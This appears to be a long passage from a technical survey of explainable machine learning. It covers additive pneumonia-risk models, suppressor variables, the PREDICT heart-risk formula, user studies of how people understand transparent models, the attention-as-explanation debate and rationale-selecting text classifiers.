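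### Accuracy against black boxes

Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients and 46 features. They fitted a GAM, then a version with added terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer. They could draw each pair term as a heat map. Training kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the larger model had 56 terms. They also tried both versions on a much larger task with 3,956 features, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of going home.

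They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who died (or returned to the hospital) than to a random patient who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (boosting) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
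| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

On these figures, the additive models lost essentially no accuracy. However, the table leaves out the neural networks of the 1990s, which Caruana and colleagues say beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data. That is slightly more than the best additive model's gain of 0.014. The fairest reading is that the additive model roughly matched the network that the project's researchers had been afraid to use.

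One could also see how the additive model reached a score. The average death rate of 10.9% is −2.1 in log odds. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35 points, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the fever added exactly 1 and every other term were zero, the total would be −0.75, or a 32% risk of death.

The asthma term lowered the predicted risk, as the rule had. Caruana and colleagues point out that an expert can set the term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which the original project had missed. They suspect that early, aggressive treatment explains both effects. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data contained no patients in that range. Normal and unmeasured heart rates were both recorded as 0, the value for 91% of patients.

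Redrawing a curve replaces data with judgement, though. Few asthmatic patients in the records went without intensive care, so an expert can't use the records to determine how high the new curve should be. Flattening the asthma term could also leave part of the pattern in place, because related features such as wheezing and chronic lung disease have their own terms, which may capture some of it. Doctors noticed the pattern only because they already knew that asthma is dangerous, but a reader with no expectations about a feature has no reason to question its curve.

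### Different curves from the same records

In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) fitted nine kinds of additive model to ten datasets. Four of the best had average AUCs within 0.002 of each other, but their curves sometimes conflicted.

Chang and colleagues fitted two versions of the same tree-based method to one of the datasets, which came from the Broward County records used in the COMPAS dispute. Race had a clear effect on predicted re-arrest in the version that works through all the features in turn, but almost none in the version that always picks whichever feature reduces the error most. The two versions' AUCs were 0.743 and 0.745, respectively. An auditor who saw only the second version's curves might conclude that race made no difference in these data, although the model could be picking up the same effect through features correlated with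 race. Similarly, a method that favours flat curves showed that the length of a defendant's stay in jail had no effect on risk, while one that fits smooth curves, called splines, showed risk rising strongly with longer stays.

Each set of curves accurately shows how its own model scores a defendant. The contradiction between the sets is a problem for people who read the curves as facts about defendants or patients, which is how researchers in medicine and ecology often use them.

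In intensive-care records, the tree-based curves for systolic blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think doctors start more aggressive treatment at these thresholds, so that patients just above one do better than patients just below it. This would be the same pattern as with asthma, and they recommend tree-based methods partly for detecting it. Yet when they kept the patients' features and generated new outcomes from a smooth curve without dips, the tree-based methods still produced a sudden jump at 225 and a drop at 175. The thresholds may be real, but the curves alone can't establish that.

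Accuracy figures don't show which curves to believe either. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues reported that splines were less accurate than trees on the pneumonia data, and inferred that the extra detail in their tree-based curves probably reflected something real. Chang and colleagues, including Caruana, later got an AUC of 0.852 from splines and 0.853 from trees on the same 14,199 patients.

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, explain why the data may not determine the curves. The simplest reason is that only the sum of the curves affects the prediction, so adding 5 points to every value of one curve and subtracting 5 from every value of another leaves the predictions unchanged. Researchers usually avoid this problem by making each curve average zero, as Caruana and colleagues did. Correlated features are a harder problem. If a curve over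 one feature closely tracks a curve over another, the training procedure can move points from one to the other with little effect on the predictions.

Zhang and colleagues used artificial data to show that an additive model can predict nearly as well as another while showing a pronounced curve for a feature with no direct effect on the outcome. The outcome depended on a feature X₅, which was the square of another feature, X₃, plus a little noise. A model that used X₅ had a typical error of 0.528, and one that used X₃ instead, and so showed a pronounced curve for it, had a typical error of 0.539. They suggest giving experts several good models to compare, which is a practical use of the Rashomon effect.

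### A large weight on an irrelevant feature

Even when the data determine a single best model, its weights can mislead. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a very short example. Let s be the signal that a researcher wants to predict and d some unrelated noise, such as a heartbeat in a recording of brain activity. There are two measurements:

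x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

The target is y = s. The best model is

ŷ = x₁ − x₂ = (s + d) − d = s

which is right every time. The weight on x₂ is −1, as large as the weight on x₁, yet x₂ contains no information about y. It is useful only because it cancels the noise in x₁. Statisticians call a feature like this a *suppressor variable*.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, describe how the same thing could happen in a clinic. A blood marker reveals a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women. Suppose that the normal level is 10 for men and 4 for women, that the disease adds 3, and that it is equally common in both sexes. A perfect formula is then

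score = marker − 4 − 6 × (1 if male, 0 if female)

The score is 3 for everyone who has the disease and 0 for everyone else. Without the term for sex, a healthy man with a reading of 10 would look sicker than an ill woman with a reading of 7. A doctor who saw the −6 might wrongly conclude that being male protects against the disease, though sex and disease have no association in this example. The asthma term in the pneumonia model also had a misleading sign, but asthmatic patients in those records did die less often.

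A suppressor can even have the largest weight in a model. Haufe and colleagues constructed a case with two features in which the second, taken alone, had almost no correlation with the answer (0.04, against 0.83 for the first). The best linear model gave the second feature twice the weight of the first, and the correlation between the model's output and the answer rose to 0.92. The second feature's weight is larger partly because its values vary much less. When each weight is multiplied by the typical spread of its feature, the second moves the output less than half as much as the first, which is still a lot for a feature with no information about the answer.

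Their remedy is to calculate how each feature varies with the model's output. In the example with s and d, x₂ gets zero because d is unrelated to s. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) shows that the curves of a GAM have the same problem and extends the remedy to them. In a 2026 presentation of this work, Clark and colleagues give examples from a model of hospital deaths. One feature was uninformative about mortality but still had an effect in the model. Another was somewhat informative, but the model used it in the opposite direction.

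Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, conclude that simple models share the limitations of post-hoc explanations, because nobody can interpret either unambiguously without knowing how the data arose. This is a serious objection to using a formula to learn about a disease, but a less serious one for someone who wants to know what the formula does. If a receptionist enters the wrong sex for a patient, the score changes by 6 points, and only the original weight, not the corrected figure of zero, explains why.

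### Claims with evidence

A formula can be open to inspection and still leave a reader with false beliefs. Merry and colleagues propose a test of inherent explainability in which people must state what they think each part of a model does and support that claim. They treat any model as a network of inputs, operations and outputs, so they can apply the same test to regressions, decision trees and neural networks.

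Each part needs a *hypothesis*, a claim in words about what it does, and *evidence* that the claim is true of the model. Suppose one part computes 2 × (age − 50)². The hypothesis might be that it produces a U-shaped risk curve with its lowest point at age 50. The evidence is that the slope, 4 × (age − 50), is zero at 50 and increases with age. If the algebra is too hard, the evidence can come from experiments, such as removing the part and recording how the output changes. A list of attributions can be evidence for a hypothesis, but on this view it isn't an explanation, because it contains no claim about how the model behaves.

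The test also requires hypotheses, again backed by evidence, about how the parts combine into groups and the groups into the whole model. If one part turns age into a risk factor and another does the same for blood pressure, a reader who knows only the parts can't tell whether the model adds the two results or multiplies them. Merry and colleagues call a model explainable if a complete set of valid hypotheses exists, and explained only as far as somebody has verified them. A model that passes the test is inherently explainable, but failing the test doesn't prove that a model isn't.

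The evidence only has to show that a claim is true of the model. The pneumonia model could meet this standard with its asthma term unchanged, because "a history of asthma lowers the score" describes it accurately. Merry and colleagues accept this and write that "A model can be inherently explainable but wrong."

### PREDICT, a heart-risk formula

The main example is PREDICT, which about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use to estimate a patient's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease, including heart disease and stroke. Researchers derived it from the records of 401,752 patients. It has twelve predictors: age, ethnicity, neighbourhood deprivation, smoking, family history, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), diabetes, blood pressure, cholesterol ratio and three types of medication. It also has three interactions: the effects of diabetes and blood pressure change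 with age, and the effect of blood pressure differs for people who take drugs to lower it.

The formula is

risk = 1 − S^exp(η)

where η is the patient's total points and S is the chance that a patient with zero points avoids the disease for five years, 0.9748 for men and 0.9832 for women. Take a man of average age, blood pressure and cholesterol who has none of the other risk factors. His points come to zero, so his risk is 1 − 0.9748, or 2.5%. Smoking multiplies exp(η) by 1.66 for men, which raises the risk to 4.1%. Diabetes multiplies it by a further 1.75 at average age, and the risk becomes 7.1%.

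Merry and colleagues wrote one claim for each predictor, four claims about how the predictors combine within groups such as demographics and treatment, and a final claim that the groups add up to η. They drafted the explanation with generative AI tools, then checked it by hand against the original publications. They conclude that PREDICT passes.

Some of the claims don't match the evidence printed beside them. One is that former smokers keep a 15–25% higher risk than people who never smoked, but the coefficients give 9% for women and 8% for men. Another is that diabetes roughly doubles the risk at age 40, but the printed coefficients and average ages give a multiplier of about 2.5 for women and 2.2 for men. The evidence given for a third is that all the demographic coefficients are statistically significant, but the one for family history is not significant in women, according to its own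 entry.

PREDICT still passes because these mistakes are easy to correct and the test requires only that a valid explanation exist. But under Merry and colleagues' distinction, the model is explainable but not yet fully explained.

The claim about blood-pressure drugs has a different weakness. The claim is that patients who take them have a 30–40% higher risk because doctors prescribe the drugs to people who are already in danger. The coefficients support the risk figure but can't confirm the explanation, which readers need to avoid concluding that the drugs cause heart attacks. This is the asthma problem in reverse, and solving it again takes knowledge from outside the model.

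### Ten thousand coefficients

Merry and colleagues then consider a regression with 10,000 features:

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀

Each part of a model with 10,000 coefficients is trivial to explain. The first feature contributes β₁ for every unit, as its coefficient shows, and the other features can be explained the same way. The obvious explanation of the whole model is that it adds up these 10,000 contributions. This is true, but a reader still can't tell which features matter or why the model makes a particular prediction.

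The model might still be explainable if its features fall into meaningful groups, such as laboratory results and medications, that people can understand one at a time. If a program generated the features, such groups may not exist. Merry and colleagues conclude that a regression of this size is most likely not explainable in any useful sense, even though many researchers treat regression as explainable by definition.

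The readmission model is a real case of the same kind. It has 4,456 terms, yet Caruana and colleagues describe its predictions as fully understandable, both for individual patients and for the model as a whole. To demonstrate this, they show the six largest terms for each of three patients. The first patient has a 93% predicted chance of returning to hospital, and the six terms, mostly counts of earlier admissions, add 1.49 points. Getting from the average patient's 8.9% to 93% takes about 4.95 points, so the six terms account for only 30% of the difference. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms don't fully explain a prediction, and estimate that often fewer than a hundred matter for any one patient, which a determined doctor could get through.

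That would explain one prediction, but it wouldn't reveal what else is in the model. Caruana and colleagues say that experts can't examine every term carefully when there are many. People found the lung-disease and chest-pain patterns because they could read all 56 terms of the pneumonia model. Among 4,456 terms, a similar pattern could go unnoticed unless someone thought to look for it. The same worry kept the neural networks out of use in the 1990s.

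### How much depends on the audience

The formal parts of the test don't distinguish PREDICT from the large regression. For both, the claim about the whole model is that its components are added together. Merry and colleagues concede that this claim is formally valid for 10,000 features, but reject it because most audiences would learn nothing from it. The test doesn't specify how many features a sum can have before it stops being informative, so someone has to decide whether 200 or 2,000 terms are acceptable.

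Much the same is true of neural networks. Merry and colleagues describe a small one with 336 connections and argue that finding meaningful parts in it is hopeless, because there are about 10¹⁰¹ possible sets of connections to search. But someone could skip the search and cover the whole network with true claims about which numbers each neuron adds up, what function it applies to the total, and how each layer feeds the next. This would fail only because nobody would understand the network any better afterwards.

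Merry and colleagues call a claim verifiable if its intended audience accepts some way of checking it as adequate. They compare this to peer review, where each field sets its own standards. But an audience can accept a false claim. Merry and colleagues suggest that if readers accept the PREDICT explanation as valid, this is evidence that their method works, but the explanation's sentence about former smokers is wrong, so readers who accepted it were mistaken.

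Putting each claim next to its evidence does make such errors easier to find, and anyone with a calculator can find this one. A regulator could make the test stricter by naming the audience and the acceptable kinds of evidence in advance, so that a company couldn't pick lenient judges. It could also test simulatability, for example by giving doctors the PREDICT explanation and asking how much higher the formula puts a former smoker's risk than that of an otherwise identical patient who never smoked. Doctors who trusted the written claim would answer 15–25%, but the coefficients give 8 or 9%.

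## What people understand when shown a transparent model

Researchers have tested how well people understand models of house prices, loans, school results and incomes. They show people a model, with its workings shown or hidden, and ask what it will predict, what would change the prediction, or whether the prediction looks wrong. The results are less favourable to transparent models than one would expect from the arguments for them.

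### Predicting the output

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four online experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of Manhattan flats with the help of a linear model. The short version of the model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

and a longer version added six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose flats for which both versions gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, with one exception, so almost nothing differed between the groups except the display.

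In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the short formula were unsurprisingly the best at guessing what the model would predict, since they could do the sum. People who saw all eight terms did worst, behind even those who saw no formula and had only watched the model price ten practice flats. The second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result. A regression can therefore be hard to follow with far fewer than 10,000 coefficients, since eight were too many here.

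Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, found no overall advantage for transparent models. They tested 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. The education group had to say whether a model would predict that a pupil would fail, and the property group whether a model would value a house at $645,000 or more. Each person saw one transparent model, either a decision tree drawn as a diagram or a linear formula, and one black box, a random forest with or without a SHAP chart. The difference between the two kinds of model was not statistically significant in either group.

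This is weaker evidence against transparent models than it sounds. Each person answered only one such question per model, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Even people who didn't see the SHAP chart had some explanation of the random forest, because everyone received a list showing how much each feature mattered to the model overall. Teachers also already know which pupils tend to fail, so some could have answered correctly without understanding the model. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), which compared tree diagrams with lists of weights, labelled the outputs only "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants couldn't use what they knew about poisonous mushrooms.

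Bell and colleagues also suggest that a black box may be both the most accurate model and the easiest to understand. They measure accuracy here as the share of correct warnings among the highest-scoring quarter of cases. On that measure, the random forest their participants saw only tied with the better of the two transparent models, at 0.70 for pupils and 0.78 for houses. Another black box scored 0.85 on houses, but no participant saw it.

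### What-if questions about a refused loan

*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) compared explanations much like those of lenders A and B. Four groups of 100 adults in France imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. One group got no explanation. The second got the complete points table of a simple model, on which they had 201 points and needed more than 210. For the other two groups, the refusal came from a small neural network. One saw a SHAP chart, and the other read two counterfactuals: the network would have accepted a loan of €3,000 to €4,000, or one that lasted less than 12 months.

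Everyone then answered two questions of each of three kinds. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of 2.

| Question | No explanation | Points table | SHAP chart | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did this feature count for or against you? | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Which change would improve your chances? | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| What would happen if another feature were different? | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

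The points table did best on the second and third kinds of question, but the SHAP chart did best on the first. The chart's colours show which features counted against the applicant, whereas a reader of the points table has to notice that 36 points for the instalment rate is the lowest score available on that row. But the table also lists the points for every alternative, which the chart leaves out, so the test partly measured whether people could look up an answer in front of them. That is still an advantage of the table, because a refused applicant wants to know what would happen if something changed.

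The counterfactuals stated both answers to the second kind of question, but people who read them scored 1.05, about what they would have got by picking at random between the two changes offered. This may be partly because one correct answer, asking for a larger loan, is hard to believe. These readers were also worse at predicting the effect of other features than people given no explanation. John-Mathews thinks the counterfactuals drew attention to two features and away from the other four. If so, a true statement about a model can make people understand the rest of it less well.

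### Misreading an accurate picture

Bell and colleagues also asked which feature mattered most to the model overall. Everyone had received a list of feature importance that contained the answer. In the housing study, 85% of people with the linear formula, 85% of those with a SHAP chart and 63% of those with neither correctly chose the house's grade. Only 26% of people who saw the decision tree did. They tended to choose the feature at the top of the diagram or one at the bottom end of a branch. The diagram seems to have led them away from an answer they already had, although some participants in all groups may have thought the question was about the individual house.

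A small invented example shows why the feature at the root of a decision tree may not matter most. The tree first splits loan applicants by whether their credit history is shorter than a year. Those with a shorter history are approved if they earn at least £50,000, and the rest if they earn at least £40,000. Credit history therefore changes the decision only for people who earn between £40,000 and £50,000, while income can change it for everyone. A reader who thinks credit history matters most has misunderstood the tree, even though the diagram shows exactly how the model decides.

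Professionals make similar mistakes. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. The models predicted from census records who earned more than $50,000 a year. Some participants saw the curves and charts of an additive model, and others saw SHAP charts of boosted trees that were about equally accurate. People with the additive model answered more questions about the charts correctly and found the work less demanding, which is a point in favour of self-explaining models. (One of the researchers was Caruana, who also led the work on the additive pneumonia model.)

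But hardly anyone in either group could explain what the score on the charts measured. It was described accurately by 5.6% of people for charts of a single prediction and by 1.9% for the curves. About half had no correct idea of what it meant, and many of these thought it was the model's prediction or the person's actual income class. These people could read a value off a curve without knowing that it stood for points.

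### Catching the model's mistakes

Seeing how a model works can make people worse at correcting its mistakes, although a common argument for transparency is that it helps them notice when the model goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with an invented 726-square-foot flat that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. A short pricing formula, which added $350,000 per bathroom, valued the flat at about $1.5 million. People who saw a formula corrected this implausible price less than people who saw only the prediction. On ordinary flats, people would have done better to accept the model's predictions than to adjust them, but seeing the short formula did not make them follow the model more closely.

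The second experiment gave the same result for the three-bathroom flat. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimate for every flat before using the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. Without the warning, seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the mistake.

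The researchers blame information overload, arguing that the details of the formula kept people from noticing how odd the flat was. That explanation fits the eight-term formula better than the short one, which has only three numbers and was the only one used in the fourth experiment. Seeing the numbers added up may instead make the total look justified. A warning would help in either case, so the experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

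The formula did help the researchers. They designed the three-bathroom flat after seeing how much the model added for each bathroom, and they say detailed debugging would have been harder with a black box. Transparency can help an auditor who has time to study a model, even if it doesn't help a user who looks at one prediction after another. The pneumonia researchers found the asthma pattern by studying a transparent model.

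People with time and training can still miss problems. Kaur and colleagues also watched 11 data scientists explore the income models, after preparing six problems for them to find. For one, they had changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. The data scientists found 2.5 of the six on average, and only four of the 11 questioned the jump at 38. One who saw the jump in the additive model said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

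In the larger survey, about half the participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. They had less confidence in the model than the other participants, especially if they were using the additive model, but they rated it just as ready for use. Participants with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

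### Confidence is not comprehension

The 11 data scientists rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7, although they missed more than half of the problems. The loan applicants in France also overestimated what they had learned. With the SHAP chart, their belief that they knew how to change their application rose from 3.97 to 4.46 on a seven-point scale, while their score on the matching test barely rose, from 0.49 to 0.55. The chart would have looked effective if John-Mathews had asked only for opinions.

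*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports a similar gap. Participants used AI to help mark arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep. They rated their confidence at 9.1 with explanations and 7.8 without. The work took about twice as long with explanations, though one participant said they made it go much faster. The extra time wasn't necessarily wasted, since another participant said the explanations made people question their own decisions.

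Some studies still rely on participants' opinions of the explanations. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), participants chose the explanation they felt they understood better, and the paper leaves tests of actual comprehension to later work. Kruschel and Bohlen (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 people how demanding they found the curves of additive models. Across 144 plots, the number of kinks (peaks and dips) explained 86.4% of the variation in the ratings. This result is useful to designers and counts against jagged tree-based curves, but it doesn't show that people read the smoother ones correctly.

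When developers do test comprehension, the tests are sometimes small. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a test in which 25 people estimated what individual features contributed and how predictions would change. Questions about the new kind of model always came first, so practice could have affected the comparison with the older kind.

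### Why the studies disagree

How well people can use a model depends less on its size than on how much of it they need to answer a question. People used the French points table well, even though it has 28 rows and the price formula has only eight terms. Each question about the table concerned only a row or two, whereas guessing a flat's price meant adding up all eight terms.

Expertise matters too, and published results probably overstate how well the average reader understands explanations. *CoAX* (2026), a study of how people use explanations to predict a model's decisions, recruited 500 people and excluded 165 for failing what it calls a straightforward comprehension check. Other studies it cites kept about three quarters of their recruits. Excluding people is reasonable when the aim is to compare explanations, but a bank can't exclude applicants who don't understand the explanations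 it gives them.

Bell and colleagues kept such people in their study. In a third of cases, participants said the system they had just used was confusing, and they rated the transparent models as more confusing than the black boxes. The paper's statistics show this difference clearly in both groups, although its discussion mentions no difference on any of its four measures. In the education study, confused participants were much worse at predicting outputs, except with the random forest that had no SHAP chart. Participants who weren't confused did best overall, and the researchers think the extra information helped them. The study can't show whether the information caused the confusion or whether people who were already struggling found more to be confused by.

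The studies also measure different things. The short price formula was the easiest to simulate, but it made people worse at catching mistakes, so a study that measured only one of these would have missed the other effect. Simulation isn't a complete test of understanding. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), which used measurements over time instead of tables, some people predicted the AI's decisions accurately but still described its rule wrongly. They would count as understanding the model in most of the other studies.

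A transparent model's advantage depends on what it is compared with. The price experiments compared formulas with predictions that had no explanation, so they can't show whether a formula is better than a post-hoc explanation. Post-hoc explanations also vary in their effects. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared feature importance scores, counterfactuals with a single value and counterfactuals with a range of values. Only the counterfactuals with ranges improved both people's understanding of the model and the trust they showed in it, relative to no explanation. If the French applicants had received the best available counterfactuals, the points table might have compared less favorably.

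### When a transparent model needs explaining

Sokol and Vogt (2023) argue in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* that transparency is necessary for comprehension but not sufficient. People still have to use the information a transparent model supplies to reason their way to an understanding of it. This takes technical skill and knowledge of the subject, which an engineer may have but a patient may lack. In one of their examples, people wrongly took a tree's root for its most important feature, even though they could see the whole tree.

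Software can do some of this reasoning when a decision tree is too large to take in. Sokol and Vogt suggest extracting short rules from such a tree, or comparing two neighbouring *leaves*, the end points that give its predictions. Suppose a loan applicant ends up at a leaf that means refusal, and the neighbouring leaf means approval and differs only in requiring an income above £40,000. The program can then tell the applicant that an income above that amount would have got the loan approved.

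That statement is a post-hoc explanation, yet it is exactly true of the tree. So a model that everyone classes as self-explaining may need the same kind of extra step as a black box once it grows large, which makes the distinction between the two less clear. Sokol and Vogt think the more important difference is where the information in the explanation comes from. Rules taken from the tree's own structure are guaranteed to be true of the tree, even if someone extracts them years later, while rules taken from a surrogate are not. However, the extracted rules tell the applicant about only one part of the tree, and the French experiment suggests that people given such a narrow view may guess badly about everything outside it.

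The experiments give less support to the other half of the claim, that transparency is necessary. Bell and colleagues' participants anticipated the random forest's outputs about as well as those of the transparent models, without seeing its internal workings. The researchers compare this to knowing what a television does without knowing how it produces a picture. Sokol and Vogt accept that a counterfactual can be true of a model even if it was computed without looking inside, though it covers only one case. Their claim is convincing if comprehension means knowing how a model works, which is what an auditor or a regulator needs. Someone who only wants to know what the model will do next may not need transparency, and would have been better off without it in the case of the eight-term price formula.

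## Text classifiers that display their own evidence

The models discussed so far use tables of named features, such as age or debt. Film reviews and hospital discharge summaries don't come in that form, and adding up points for each word would lose any meaning that depends on word order. Researchers used neural networks for such texts and tried to keep them self-explaining by building in one readable part that marks the words a prediction supposedly rests on. One design gives every word a weight, and another picks out a short passage and discards the rest. In both designs, the reader may learn little or nothing from the marked words about how the network reached its output, although researchers once considered both self-explaining by construction.

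### Attention weights

A text classifier with attention first turns each word into a *vector*, a list of numbers. An encoder, typically a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, then replaces these with new vectors, h₁ to hₙ, that take the surrounding words into account. The attention mechanism gives each new vector a weight between 0 and 1, so that the weights add up to 1, and computes the sum

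h = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

The final layer makes its prediction from h alone. Because the text affects the prediction only through this sum, a large weight αₜ looked like proof that word t was important. Researchers shaded the heavily weighted words and presented them as the reasons for the network's prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show how important each input is to a prediction. They used film reviews, tweets about drug side effects, news articles, discharge summaries, question answering and pairs of sentences. They reasoned that if the weights show importance, the weights should agree with other measures of it, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

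The gradient, one of the other measures, is how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input. The table shows how well the gradient's ranking of the words agreed with attention's, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The last column is for a much simpler encoder that processes each word separately. Ranges cover the two classes in each task.

| Task | Recurrent encoder | Word-by-word encoder |
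|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Online posts, hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Discharge summaries, diabetes or not | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 |

Gradients aren't a definitive measure of importance either, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge, and many irrelevant words in a long text could lower their agreement with attention. But gradients generally agreed much better with a third measure, the change in output when a word is deleted, than attention did with either.

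Jain and Wallace then changed the weights and left the rest of the network alone. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the network's output stayed at 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Shuffling the weights at random typically moved the output by only 0.006. Other texts in every task gave similar results. The main exception was the summaries of patients with diabetes, where a few words reveal the diagnosis and shuffling the weights did change the prediction.

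### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had overridden the attention weights separately for each text, whereas a network computes them with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Nobody had shown that a trained network would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention might offer an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

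In one of their own tests on the two-class tasks, they forced all the weights to be equal. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the sports posts, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes. Where equal weights do just as well, it is not surprising that shuffled ones do too, and there is no point in reading the weights as reasons.

Another test used a simple network that read each word without its neighbours and combined the words using the recurrent network's weights. On the diabetes task, it scored 0.753 with those weights, 0.699 when it learned its own, and 0.404 when all the weights were equal. So the recurrent network's weights aren't arbitrary, since they pick out words that help with the task. But the recurrent network itself may not have relied on those words in proportion to their weights.

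Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole new networks to copy the original's predictions while spreading attention as differently as possible. On film reviews, one such network scored 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, even though its attention weights differed from the original's by more than half the maximum possible amount. The simple network did much worse with these new weights than with the original ones, scoring 0.700 instead of 0.905. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention may still supply plausible explanations, but that the result should worry anyone who wants one true account of how inputs lead to outputs.

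The copied networks are weaker evidence against attention than Jain and Wallace's result for a single network. Two networks can make the same predictions in different ways, just as additive models of equal accuracy had different curves for the Broward defendants, so each set of weights could be true of its own network. In the single network, moving the weight from "waste" to "was" didn't change the prediction, so a large weight on "waste" wasn't needed to reach it.

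### What the weights are weights of

This can happen because the recurrent encoder mixes information from the rest of the review, possibly including "waste", into the vector for "was" before the attention mechanism weights it. A three-word review can illustrate the effect, with one invented number standing in for each vector. Negative numbers push towards a negative prediction.

| | "what" | "a" | "waste" | Sum with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | Sum with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
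|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word read separately | 0 | 0 | −3 | −2.4 | −0.3 |
| Each word read in context | −2.8 | −2.9 | −3 | −2.97 | −2.83 |

When the encoder processes each word separately, moving the weight from "waste" to "what" nearly wipes out the negative score. When it processes the words in context, all three vectors contain much the same information, so moving the weight hardly changes the score. This fits the better agreement that Jain and Wallace found for the word-by-word encoder. Even with that encoder, though, a word's weight isn't its contribution. With the second set of weights in the top row, "what" has a weight of 0.8 but contributes nothing, because 0.8 × 0 = 0.

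Madsen and colleagues draw the general lesson that it is a mistake to assign a vector's weight to the word in its position. The weighted sum is easy to interpret, and its weights accurately show how much of each vector goes into it. But the designers constrained only this part of the network, and a black box produces the vectors.

Attention has become more common, but it is less accepted as an explanation than it once was. Large language models stack many layers of it, so most layers weight vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, reports that raw attention weights can't fully explain predictions, though it expects the debate to continue. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful importance scores should prefer attention to saliency methods, which were designed to produce them.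 In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) studied people on tasks where attention weights do match other measures of importance, and still concluded that attention doesn't work as an explanation. However, they measured trust and reliance, which don't establish whether an explanation is true, since people can trust a false one.

### Predicting from a selected passage

Jain and Wallace thought designs that discard most of the text were more promising. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola had introduced one in 2016 that uses two networks. A *selector* processes the whole text and picks out a few words, and a *predictor* makes the prediction from those words alone. The researcher trains the two together to predict accurately, with penalties for selecting too many words or words that are scattered. Nobody has to mark the right words in advance.

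Attention only gives some words less weight, but here the predictor never receives the unselected words, so they can't affect its prediction. The selected words therefore seem bound to be a faithful explanation. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes this guarantee as the design's special advantage.

The guarantee covers the predictor, but the selector processes the whole text. For example, if the two networks are trained on beer reviews that contain both commas and full stops, the selector could classify each review as positive or not, then pass on a full stop if it is and a comma if it isn't.

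| Review | Selected evidence | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "Dark brown, with a thick, lasting head." | . | positive |
| "Cloudy, flat, and no head at all." | , | negative |

The predictor needs only two rules: a full stop means positive and a comma means negative. If the selector classifies every review correctly, accuracy is perfect, and a single punctuation mark satisfies any limit on length. Yet the reader doesn't learn why the first beer got a good review, because the selector based its decision on the thick head and displayed only a full stop. For a reader who has worked out the code, the full stop just repeats the prediction, like lender D's printout, while a reader who hasn't may think the model rates reviews as positive because they contain full stops.

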